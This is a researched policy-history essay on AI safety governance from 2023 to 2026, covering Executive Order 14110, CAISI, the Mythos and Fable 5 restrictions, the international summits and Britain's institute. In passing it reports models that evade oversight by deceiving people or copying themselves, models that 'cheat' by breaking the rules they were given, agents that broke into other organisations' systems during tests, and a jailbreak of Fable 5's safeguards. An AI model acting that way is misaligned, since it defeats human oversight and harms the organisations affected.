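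An earlier email points to the limits of RAND's influence. On 19 April, Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email to Politico and said the plan was not final. Matheny also recommended licensing to a House committee. The White House instead adopted a reporting requirement, a much weaker measure that the president could impose alone.

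The April plan bears on whether safety advocates were simply the AI industry's inside channel, as Lazzaro suggested of Open Philanthropy's network. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In April and May 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion, and that September Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Despite the shared donors, RAND's leaders took a position on licensing, the year's most important regulatory question, that a co-founder of Anthropic publicly opposed.

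RAND could have shaped section 4, as it claims, because it was advising before the text was final, but no published document shows a rule entering the draft because RAND proposed it. Buchanan's group already believed in controlling computing power before RAND was involved, and the safety tests to be reported came from the July commitments. RAND may well have turned these into workable definitions. ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order* highlights the computing threshold and a commissioned report on biological risks among the order's biosecurity measures, and Alstott's testimony had also concentrated on biosecurity. RAND plausibly influenced details like these, and that influence would matter to anyone bound by them. Without RAND, there would probably still have been an order, and probably some kind of reporting rule.

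Many other people also helped. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that, according to aides, the former president helped draft the policy. Alstott and Matheny had worked in the Biden White House, so RAND was sending its recommendations to their former colleagues and was not entirely an outsider.

### Britain's taskforce and summit

Britain announced its taskforce on foundation models on 13 March, in an update to its foreign and security policy. GPT-4 came out a day later and the pause letter nine days later, so neither can explain the original decision. On 29 March, ministers published a white paper that rejected new legislation and left AI to existing regulators. When the government gave the taskforce £100 million in April, it said the money would make Britain competitive and build national capability in AI, as well as promote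 safe use. The government modelled the taskforce on the COVID Vaccine Taskforce.

The taskforce's purpose changed afterwards. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement appeared six days later, and within a day Sunak publicly assured people that the government was looking at the matter carefully. He announced the summit on 7 June. Later that month he appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had written in the Financial Times in April that the race towards "God-like AI" had to slow down. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the basis of the AI Safety Institute in November.

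The evidence that public warnings influenced policy is stronger in Britain than in Washington. Sunak responded directly to the statement and chose a well-known author of such warnings to run the new body. But existential risk had already come up at a Downing Street meeting before the statement was published, with three company heads who then signed it. The statement may have given Sunak public cover for a concern he already had. Boak and O'Brien noted that he also hoped to make Britain a hub for AI safety, and hosting the first summit was an inexpensive way for a medium-sized country to claim that role.

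Quiet influence is harder to assess. Politico wrote in October 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism, the movement behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The appointments make that plausible for the work done from the summer onwards, but the researchers' role in that work cannot explain why the taskforce was announced in March, with a different purpose. Earlier official work explains why Britain had a funded body it could redirect. Alarm, company access and advocates' expertise all help to explain why that body turned towards extreme risks, but I would not rank the three by importance using only the available dates.

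China is a more useful comparison with the United States than Britain is for isolating the effect of lobbying, because Britain and the United States both had active safety advocates with ties to the same funders and companies. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought a final version into force in August, without a comparable campaign by Western-style safety groups. The rules dealt heavily with what chatbots could say. This suggests that ChatGPT alone could push a government to act quickly, and that local officials and advisers did more to determine what the rules covered. One comparison between such different political systems is weak evidence, but it fits the American evidence, in which the president's alarm determined how quickly the government acted and several groups with prepared ideas supplied the text.

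### What the closed files could settle

Dated drafts of section 4, with a record of who commented and when, would show whether the reporting rule or its threshold came from RAND. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its role by 27 September 2024 and also asked about meetings. A full answer would help, but RAND could describe only its own contribution, not the other advice officials had received.

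The White House's own files would be better evidence. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030, five years after he left office, though he can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years. Congressional committees can seek access sooner. Even with a complete set of drafts, researchers could learn who wrote a sentence but not whether a frightened president would have accepted a different one.

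## The US executive order and safety institute after the change of government

Accounts differ on RAND's role in drafting section 4 of Executive Order 14110, but the section's text is public, as is much of what agencies did in response.

Section 4.2 required any company training, or planning to train, a sufficiently large model to report how it protected the model from theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and how the model had performed in red-team tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

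The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping people make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and evading human control. Because nobody can apply that definition before a model is trained, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote a better criterion. Reporting began at 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it began at 10^23, a thousand times lower. By most outside estimates, no model on the market in October 2023 had reached 10^26.

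The threshold for reporting a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running flat out, would reach the model threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum. At 40% of it, the same run would take about a month.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden based the reporting rule in section 4.2 of his order on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that he stretched the Act beyond its scope, since earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. But the Act also lets presidents demand information from industry, and the rule demanded only information, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a licensing scheme.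 No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

Most of the other safety provisions assigned work to agencies. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Department of Energy had to build facilities for testing models. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reported on the benefits and risks of models whose weights anyone can download. Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to do much of the technical work. The order did not name the institute, so revoking the order would not abolish it.

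### Completed tasks and reduced risks

*Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, a project of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, divides the order into 150 requirements. It counts a requirement as implemented only if public evidence other than a White House fact sheet confirms it. The White House claimed that agencies had met every deadline, and Stanford checked the first two large batches.

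| Deadline | Requirements claimed complete | Confirmed by Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |

Of the 20 requirements that Stanford could not confirm at 180 days, 11 were partly done and nine lacked conclusive evidence. Across the whole order, agencies had implemented 54 of the 150 requirements and started another 25. Agencies may have done more than these counts show, because they have good reasons not to publish everything they do on national security.

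In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all the 270-day tasks on schedule. By the order's first anniversary it claimed success on more than a hundred tasks, according to Andrews's *The White House AI executive order*. Stanford's published checks, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, stop at day 180, but their results are a reason to treat the White House's later claims as upper estimates.

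A perfect completion rate would mean only that agencies had done their assignments. NIST's guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, the first safety item on the July list, counted as complete once NIST had released a draft for public comment. Developers did not have to follow even the final version. More than 200 new AI staff across government and the Energy Department's test facilities made officials more likely to recognise a dangerous model, but section 4 gave them no power to stop a company from releasing one.

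Andrews found that much of the order was guidance for federal agencies with little effect on private companies. Kirk Nahra, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, expected the effect to come later. He told clients that they would "be judged in a couple of years on standards that don't exist now". His forecast was reasonable if the government kept working on the standards.

The reporting requirement affected developers more directly than the order's other provisions. Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly but had not finalised its rule when Biden left office. Companies reported in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether any report changed an official's decision.

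### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in a document that described its revocations as "the first of many steps" (Federal Register, 2025). According to Mondaq's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*, he also told two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as needed. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review AI policies in particular, so work that agencies had already finished was at risk as well as unfinished work.

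| Provision | Under Biden | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on large models | In force; quarterly rule proposed | Gone, with no compulsory federal replacement |
| Red-teaming guidelines | NIST publishes a draft | Draft still online |
| Definition of "dual-use foundation model" | In the order | Still in NIST's glossary |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Budget office issues memo M-24-10 | Memo rescinded |
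| Government testing of frontier models | Institute has agreements with two developers | Renamed institute has agreements with five |

The second and third rows are weak evidence of durability. In May 2026, NIST's glossary still used the order's definition of *dual-use foundation model*, and in August NIST still hosted draft guidelines that cite the revoked section as their purpose. Neither is binding, and both may be online only because nobody has taken them down.

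The first and last rows, on reporting and testing, matter more. The companies' duty to report depended entirely on Biden's order and ended with it. Testing continued. It did not need the order because it had started as a voluntary arrangement between developers and an institute in NIST, an agency that Congress created and funds.

### From safety institute to standards center

The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI kept its core function of testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In July 2025 Trump's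 AI Action Plan, his administration's main statement of AI policy, gave CAISI the lead role in assessments related to national security.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta was not included, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than what it will refuse to do. Specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute set up under Biden in November 2024.

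CAISI took on work beyond testing models for dangerous capabilities. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists a project on evaluating systems without exposing confidential data, a joint project on evaluation methods with the agency that buys much of the government's technology, and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

The institute's funding and staffing are harder to trace. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it in 2024, a small fraction of the £100 million that Britain had given its own taskforce a year earlier. NIST's May announcement gives the number of evaluations but not the number of employees. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months and that CAISI might not be able to review that many properly.

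Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to become the center's director. He lasted four days before Chris Fall replaced him. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic while the administration was fighting the company over military uses of its models. Burns lost the job over the frontier-developer experience that qualifies someone to run such a center, which is a bad sign for the insider strategy.

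CAISI also has no statute of its own. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but Congress had passed none by May 2026, so a Commerce secretary could close or redirect it.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected companies access first so that they could strengthen their defences. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes officials' alarm at systems that can find unknown software flaws, write working code to exploit them and run complex attacks with little human help. Governments, banks and utilities were worried too, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

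Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was unusually involved in AI policy after Mythos and belonged to a White House group that wanted an order on frontier models. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other Trump allies also pressed the president to make testing mandatory. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the next day. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air.

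*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the fullest account. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, phoned the president that morning without telling the staff who had prepared the order. He reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". One unnamed source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", using a hostile name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. This is only one remark, but it suggests that a link with safety advocates could now count against a proposal, even one that officials had written in response to hacking.

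Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The final order added the Commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, and it cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concludes that Sacks delayed the order but lost the argument over its substance. He seems right about the order's structure, but the shorter review period gives testers two-thirds less time.

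The order resembles Biden's less than the shared interest in testing would suggest.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Computing power used in training | A classified test of its cyber capabilities |
| What companies must do | Report safety test results | Nothing; they may offer early access |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce secretary | Director of the National Security Agency |
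| Dangers in the definition | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together. The Associated Press and several law firms described the 30 days as a period before public release, but a public launch could come much later. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of models.

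### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict access to two Anthropic models. The company had just launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with extra safeguards for public use, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June, the department barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately separate those users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone.

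The directive was an export control. It required any foreign person to have a licence from Commerce to use the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls.

The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to CNN, Amazon had found it (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the jailbreak's importance. The company said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It also said that its own staff, the US government,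 Britain's institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, and Commerce published no technical evidence that anyone could use to check Anthropic's account.

On 26 June the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what had changed in the model.

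Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon makes the motive hard to judge. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. But OpenAI also faced restrictions. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first released it to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

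The order's ban on licensing protected companies very little because it limited only what officials could do under the same section of the order. Before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without settled rules, the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Fable's suspension, which came after the signing, fits that description. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

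### What agencies have carried out since

The June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the classified test and the voluntary framework. In early July they were still negotiating release standards with companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that by late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how review would work and whether companies could really refuse it.

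An official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was final and that industry would discuss it at the White House the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

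Nobody can repeat Stanford's exercise on this order's most important section, because the test is deliberately classified and outsiders can't compare an unpublished framework with what agencies then do. Some secrecy is sensible, since a public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. The case for keeping the criteria for choosing trusted partners secret is weaker, because they determine which companies can defend themselves early. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), one of its fellows is working on a proposal to publish those criteria and add independent assessment.

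In October, days after technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump created another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vance, Bessent, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He had already rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that other countries would carry on.

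Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. Sacks had also shifted his position. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he backed the idea of a slowdown, while telling company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

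### Survival or a second start

Government testing may have returned because insider work had lasted or because Mythos frightened officials into starting again, and there is good evidence for both explanations.

The timeline suggests that the institute, now called CAISI, survived the change of government. It opened in 2023, signed its first agreements with developers in 2024 and never closed. Trump's Action Plan gave it national security work nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and News Ghana links the agreements of May 2026 to a pledge the administration made in July 2025. CAISI could sign agreements with three more developers within weeks of the alarm over Mythos because it already had model contracts, testers and a taskforce. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the order as largely an extension of CAISI's arrangements.

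The case for a new start rests on what officials did with that inheritance. For more than sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued no order on testing frontier models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* identifies the June order as Trump's first to give the federal government a role in assessing what advanced systems can do, and he signed it within two months of Mythos. The order had the National Security Agency decide which models it covers and the Commerce secretary consult NIST. It dropped biological weapons and loss of control, the dangers that safety advocates had worked hardest to get officials to consider. When Commerce wanted Fable 5 off the market, it used export law, which did not depend on anything the advocates had built.

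The testing body probably existed because of insider work, and the president probably wanted one because of Mythos. CAISI might have carried on quietly with two developers if Mythos hadn't appeared. The government would probably still have reacted to Mythos without CAISI, but more slowly and with fewer people who had tested such models before. The advocates' share of the credit is less certain, because the companies also chose to keep cooperating, and early contact with regulators suits them.

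A dated list of CAISI's evaluations would narrow the uncertainty. If most of the 40 took place before April 2026, CAISI kept testing at a serious pace through the administration's most hostile period. If most came later, CAISI survived but had little to do until Mythos.

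## International summits and safety institutes outside the United States

Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Vice President Harris, speaking in London the same day, announced the US safety institute. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced at least one declaration, none of which binds a government or a company.

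| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Severe risks | Obligations | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None; governments "resolve" to cooperate | First safety institutes; an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | None; ministers plan to propose risk thresholds | Network of institutes; no thresholds in the Paris text |
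| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | No warning of catastrophic harm | None | Britain renames its institute three days later |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, Britain and China | None; "potential security aspects" | None; "voluntary and non-binding" schemes | Platforms for sharing tools and examples |

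### How the declarations changed

The summits' warnings became more precise in Seoul and later disappeared. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has a passage on cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control", besides the phrase about catastrophe. Six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers said that a dangerous model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

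The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. With thresholds, governments would have known when to act on risks that they had so far only agreed existed. The Paris declaration contained none, so the subject was covered only by the promises that companies had made separately in Seoul.

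Fewer governments endorsed the more detailed ministers' statement than the Bletchley declaration. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the declaration but not the statement, although the EU took part on behalf of its members, including Ireland. China attended the ministerial meeting without joining the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Only ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The same eleven had met ten AI companies at Bletchley to discuss testing, according to the British chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). This small group of allies did most of the institution-building but got less attention than the longer list of countries.

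In Paris, governments pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), goes further in the same direction, using the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentioning "safety" or "risk". More countries endorsed it than any earlier text, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of what a summit achieved on safety. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

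Britain's emphasis had changed too. It had called the Bletchley summit to discuss dangerous models, but its technology department, DSIT, titled its announcement for the New Delhi summit *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). The trade association techUK (2026) describes the series of summits as a move "from safety to competitive advantage".

The change of US government does not fully explain this shift. When leaders met in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before Trump took office, they were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers several possible explanations, including competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. France and India also had their own reasons for hosting summits, and the Bletchley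 declaration did not require them to keep its agenda.

### Why the United States and Britain refused the Paris text

The British government said it objected to the declaration because it was too weak. A spokesperson told the BBC that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told Parliament that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces her answer.

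Ministers were less forthcoming about the wording. In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with the details and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the declaration, the Law Gazette reported. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Americans reportedly disliked the text's focus on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025). He also warned against excessive regulation, but that explains the administration's general attitude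 better than its refusal to sign, because the declaration did not regulate anything.

Britain and the United States both then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which makes their reasons for not signing in Paris harder to take at face value. The declaration has no passage on national security and is no clearer than the Paris text on global governance, so Britain's stated objections should have applied at least as strongly. Perhaps Britain's priorities had changed within a year, or it had not wanted to sign in Paris without the United States. The American position looks only slightly more consistent, because the New Delhi text refers to "respecting national sovereignty" but also calls for more international cooperation and for sharing AI's benefits with all humanity.

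### Britain's institute

Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute survived a change of government eight months later, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would leave bias and free speech to others. This was a mild change for advocates worried about catastrophe, since the institute kept working on most of the subjects they cared about.

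The UK institute also kept its resources. In 2025 its website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The funding was several times what Congress had allowed the US institute in 2024. In October 2026 the government promised the UK institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

In 2026 the institute published findings on what it calls cheating, when a model acts outside its task or breaks rules it has been given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the main worry, that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. The institute also helped attack the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic launched it.

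The institute's access to models proved less secure than its money or staff. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Testing had stopped because the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The official announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), put it more diplomatically, saying that the new evaluations followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

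This interruption is the clearest case so far of an institution staying intact while losing its practical effect. Britain had kept and funded its institute through an election and a change of name, but a foreign government could still stop it from testing the models that mattered most.

Even so, the institute has outlasted the political mood that produced it, unlike the Bletchley declaration. The host of the next summit will write a new declaration, but closing the institute would mean dismissing staff whose skills the government would find hard to replace. The institute's work can also appeal to ministers with little interest in catastrophic risk because, as Whittlestone points out, monitoring AI capabilities helps a government spot useful technology and defend itself against outside threats. Britain announced the extra £120 million two days after governments and companies had shut down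 websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language.

An institute that survives because it is useful for cybersecurity may spend more of its time on cybersecurity. Advocates who wanted a public body to study loss of control have reason to care about what the institute tests as well as whether it survives.

Its survival is also weak evidence that AI has become safer. The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, whatever its tests find. Better evidence comes from cases in which a developer fixed something because of those tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses in their safeguards that British and American government testers had found and the companies had then repaired. Companies have reasons to look cooperative, but they gain little from admitting flaws, so these accounts deserve some weight. They show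 that testing improved particular safeguards, but not that it kept a dangerous model off the market.

### The network and the scientific report

The institutes' network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the summit leaders' declaration. Its signatories expressed a "shared ambition" to build a network and listed what it might do, such as exchanging tests and data, sharing information about models, and monitoring incidents. Members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

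A common testing method would be useful because, without one, a developer could choose the government whose tests its model passes. But the network of safety institutes has no inspectors of its own and depends on what its members are allowed to share. When the US government cut off foreign testers, membership in the same network as the American institute evidently did not protect the British one.

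The International AI Safety Report has kept to its schedule. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support it, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, leads the researchers who write it. They published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, but does not recommend particular policies.

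Ministers in Seoul had said they looked forward to the full report and wanted to turn shared understanding into practical measures. They received it less than two weeks before the Paris summit, but the summit's declaration did not warn of catastrophic harm. The second edition appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit, whose declaration did not warn of it either. Officials may have used the report in ways a declaration would not show, such as to decide what their institutes should test. But a shared account of the evidence was not enough to keep severe risks on the summits' agenda.

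### The British bill that never came

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. By September 2026 it had not introduced such a bill.

The British government had a large enough majority to pass an AI bill, but ministers chose not to introduce one, which makes this a good test of what access to them can achieve. They had been willing to keep funding the institute, which required nothing of AI companies. A bill would have placed duties on mostly American companies while Britain was trying to attract their investment and stay on good terms with Washington. These concerns may explain the delay, though the government has not confirmed this.

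The UK government's position began to shift after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In his October speech Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government was considering amending a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords so that it could identify and review serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on operators of essential services that suffered an attack. Both remarks appear in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

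Meanwhile, ControlAI drafted a far stricter bill that would ban superintelligent systems, and Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced it in September as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

The interruption in testing makes the lack of a statute matter more. Without a statute, the institute relies on companies to offer their models voluntarily. A law could require companies to submit any frontier model for testing before selling it in Britain. But it could not make the US government permit those tests, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might keep its model out of Britain. Legislation would have strengthened Britain's position in the argument with Washington without guaranteeing that Britain would win.

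### Quieter work at the OECD, G7 and UN

Some of the international work took place between summits and attracted much less attention. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the accompanying reporting framework, a list of questions about safety practices that companies answer in public. The answers let outsiders compare companies, although no company has to reply.

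CeSIA says it helped write some of the questions. Its co-founder, Charbel, claims the group added one about protecting whistleblowers and another about thresholds for severe risks. These additions and part of a UNESCO draft on red lines for AI are among the few results he specifically credits to CeSIA.

A commenter named Tom, who works in the same French policy circles, thought that CeSIA's actions were unlikely to have caused the successes the post partly credited to it, and that such influence is very hard to measure. Charbel then edited the post to make clear that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the meetings behind those successes. Tom replied that the change addressed most of his concern. A colleague had already objected that public pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could succeed. Charbel partly agreed, and said that press coverage in English had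 made many officials easier to reach.

The question on whistleblowers is better evidence of CeSIA's influence than the question on thresholds. Ministers had discussed thresholds for severe risks in Seoul, so an official could have taken that question from their statement. CeSIA's method makes the source harder to identify, because Charbel advises showing policymakers that another official document already contains the idea. Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul texts mention whistleblowers. A dated draft without the whistleblower question, followed by a CeSIA memo proposing it, would therefore be stronger evidence than the same sequence for the thresholds question.

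The UN has a wider membership and has moved more slowly. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a consensus resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July 2026 governments met in Geneva for a two-day dialogue on AI governance. Charbel describes the Trump administration as actively hostile to AI governance at the UN and says American positions are the ultimate obstacle in several international forums. He concedes that CeSIA will have to postpone much of its strategy if the United States keeps refusing until 2028.

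He also accepts that an election can end access to an executive. Tom still worried that, in a ministry where only three or four people matter, one group's bad advice could also end access for every other group. Because the work is private, he argued, nobody outside would know enough to criticise or correct the advice.

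## Audits of what AI companies did with their promises

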